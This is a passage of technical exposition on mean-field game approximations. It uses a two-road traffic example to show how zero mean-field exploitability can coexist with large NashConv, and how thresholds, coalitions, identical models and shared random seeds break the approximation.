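In the finite game, a driver on road A adds to their own delay. That trip takes an average of 1/2 + 1/(2N) hours, so a driver who always took road B instead of tossing a coin would save 1/(4N) hours on average. With 100 drivers, that is nine seconds. The largest gain shrinks to zero as N grows, but NashConv sums the gains of all N drivers and stays at a quarter of an hour. A mean-field exploitability of zero therefore doesn't imply a small NashConv, even in this well-behaved game.

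The approximation can fail if payoffs have a threshold. If road A jammed completely whenever more than half the drivers used it, a few extra drivers could change everyone's journey, however large the population.

It also ignores coalitions that include a substantial share of the population. If a tenth of the drivers coordinated and sent only a quarter of their group onto road A, the group's members would save about 22 seconds each on average, whether N was a thousand or a million. If every car ran the same model, an update that lowered the probability of choosing road A from 1/2 to 1/4 would save drivers nearly four minutes each on average.

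Copies that share a random seed violate the condition that agents randomise independently. If all the cars follow the same coin toss, half the time they all take road A and the trip takes an hour, and the other half they all take road B and it takes 30 minutes. The average journey rises from 30 minutes to 45. Any driver could save 15 minutes on average by always taking road B, but a mean-field calculation that assumes independent coin tosses still gives an exploitability of zero.
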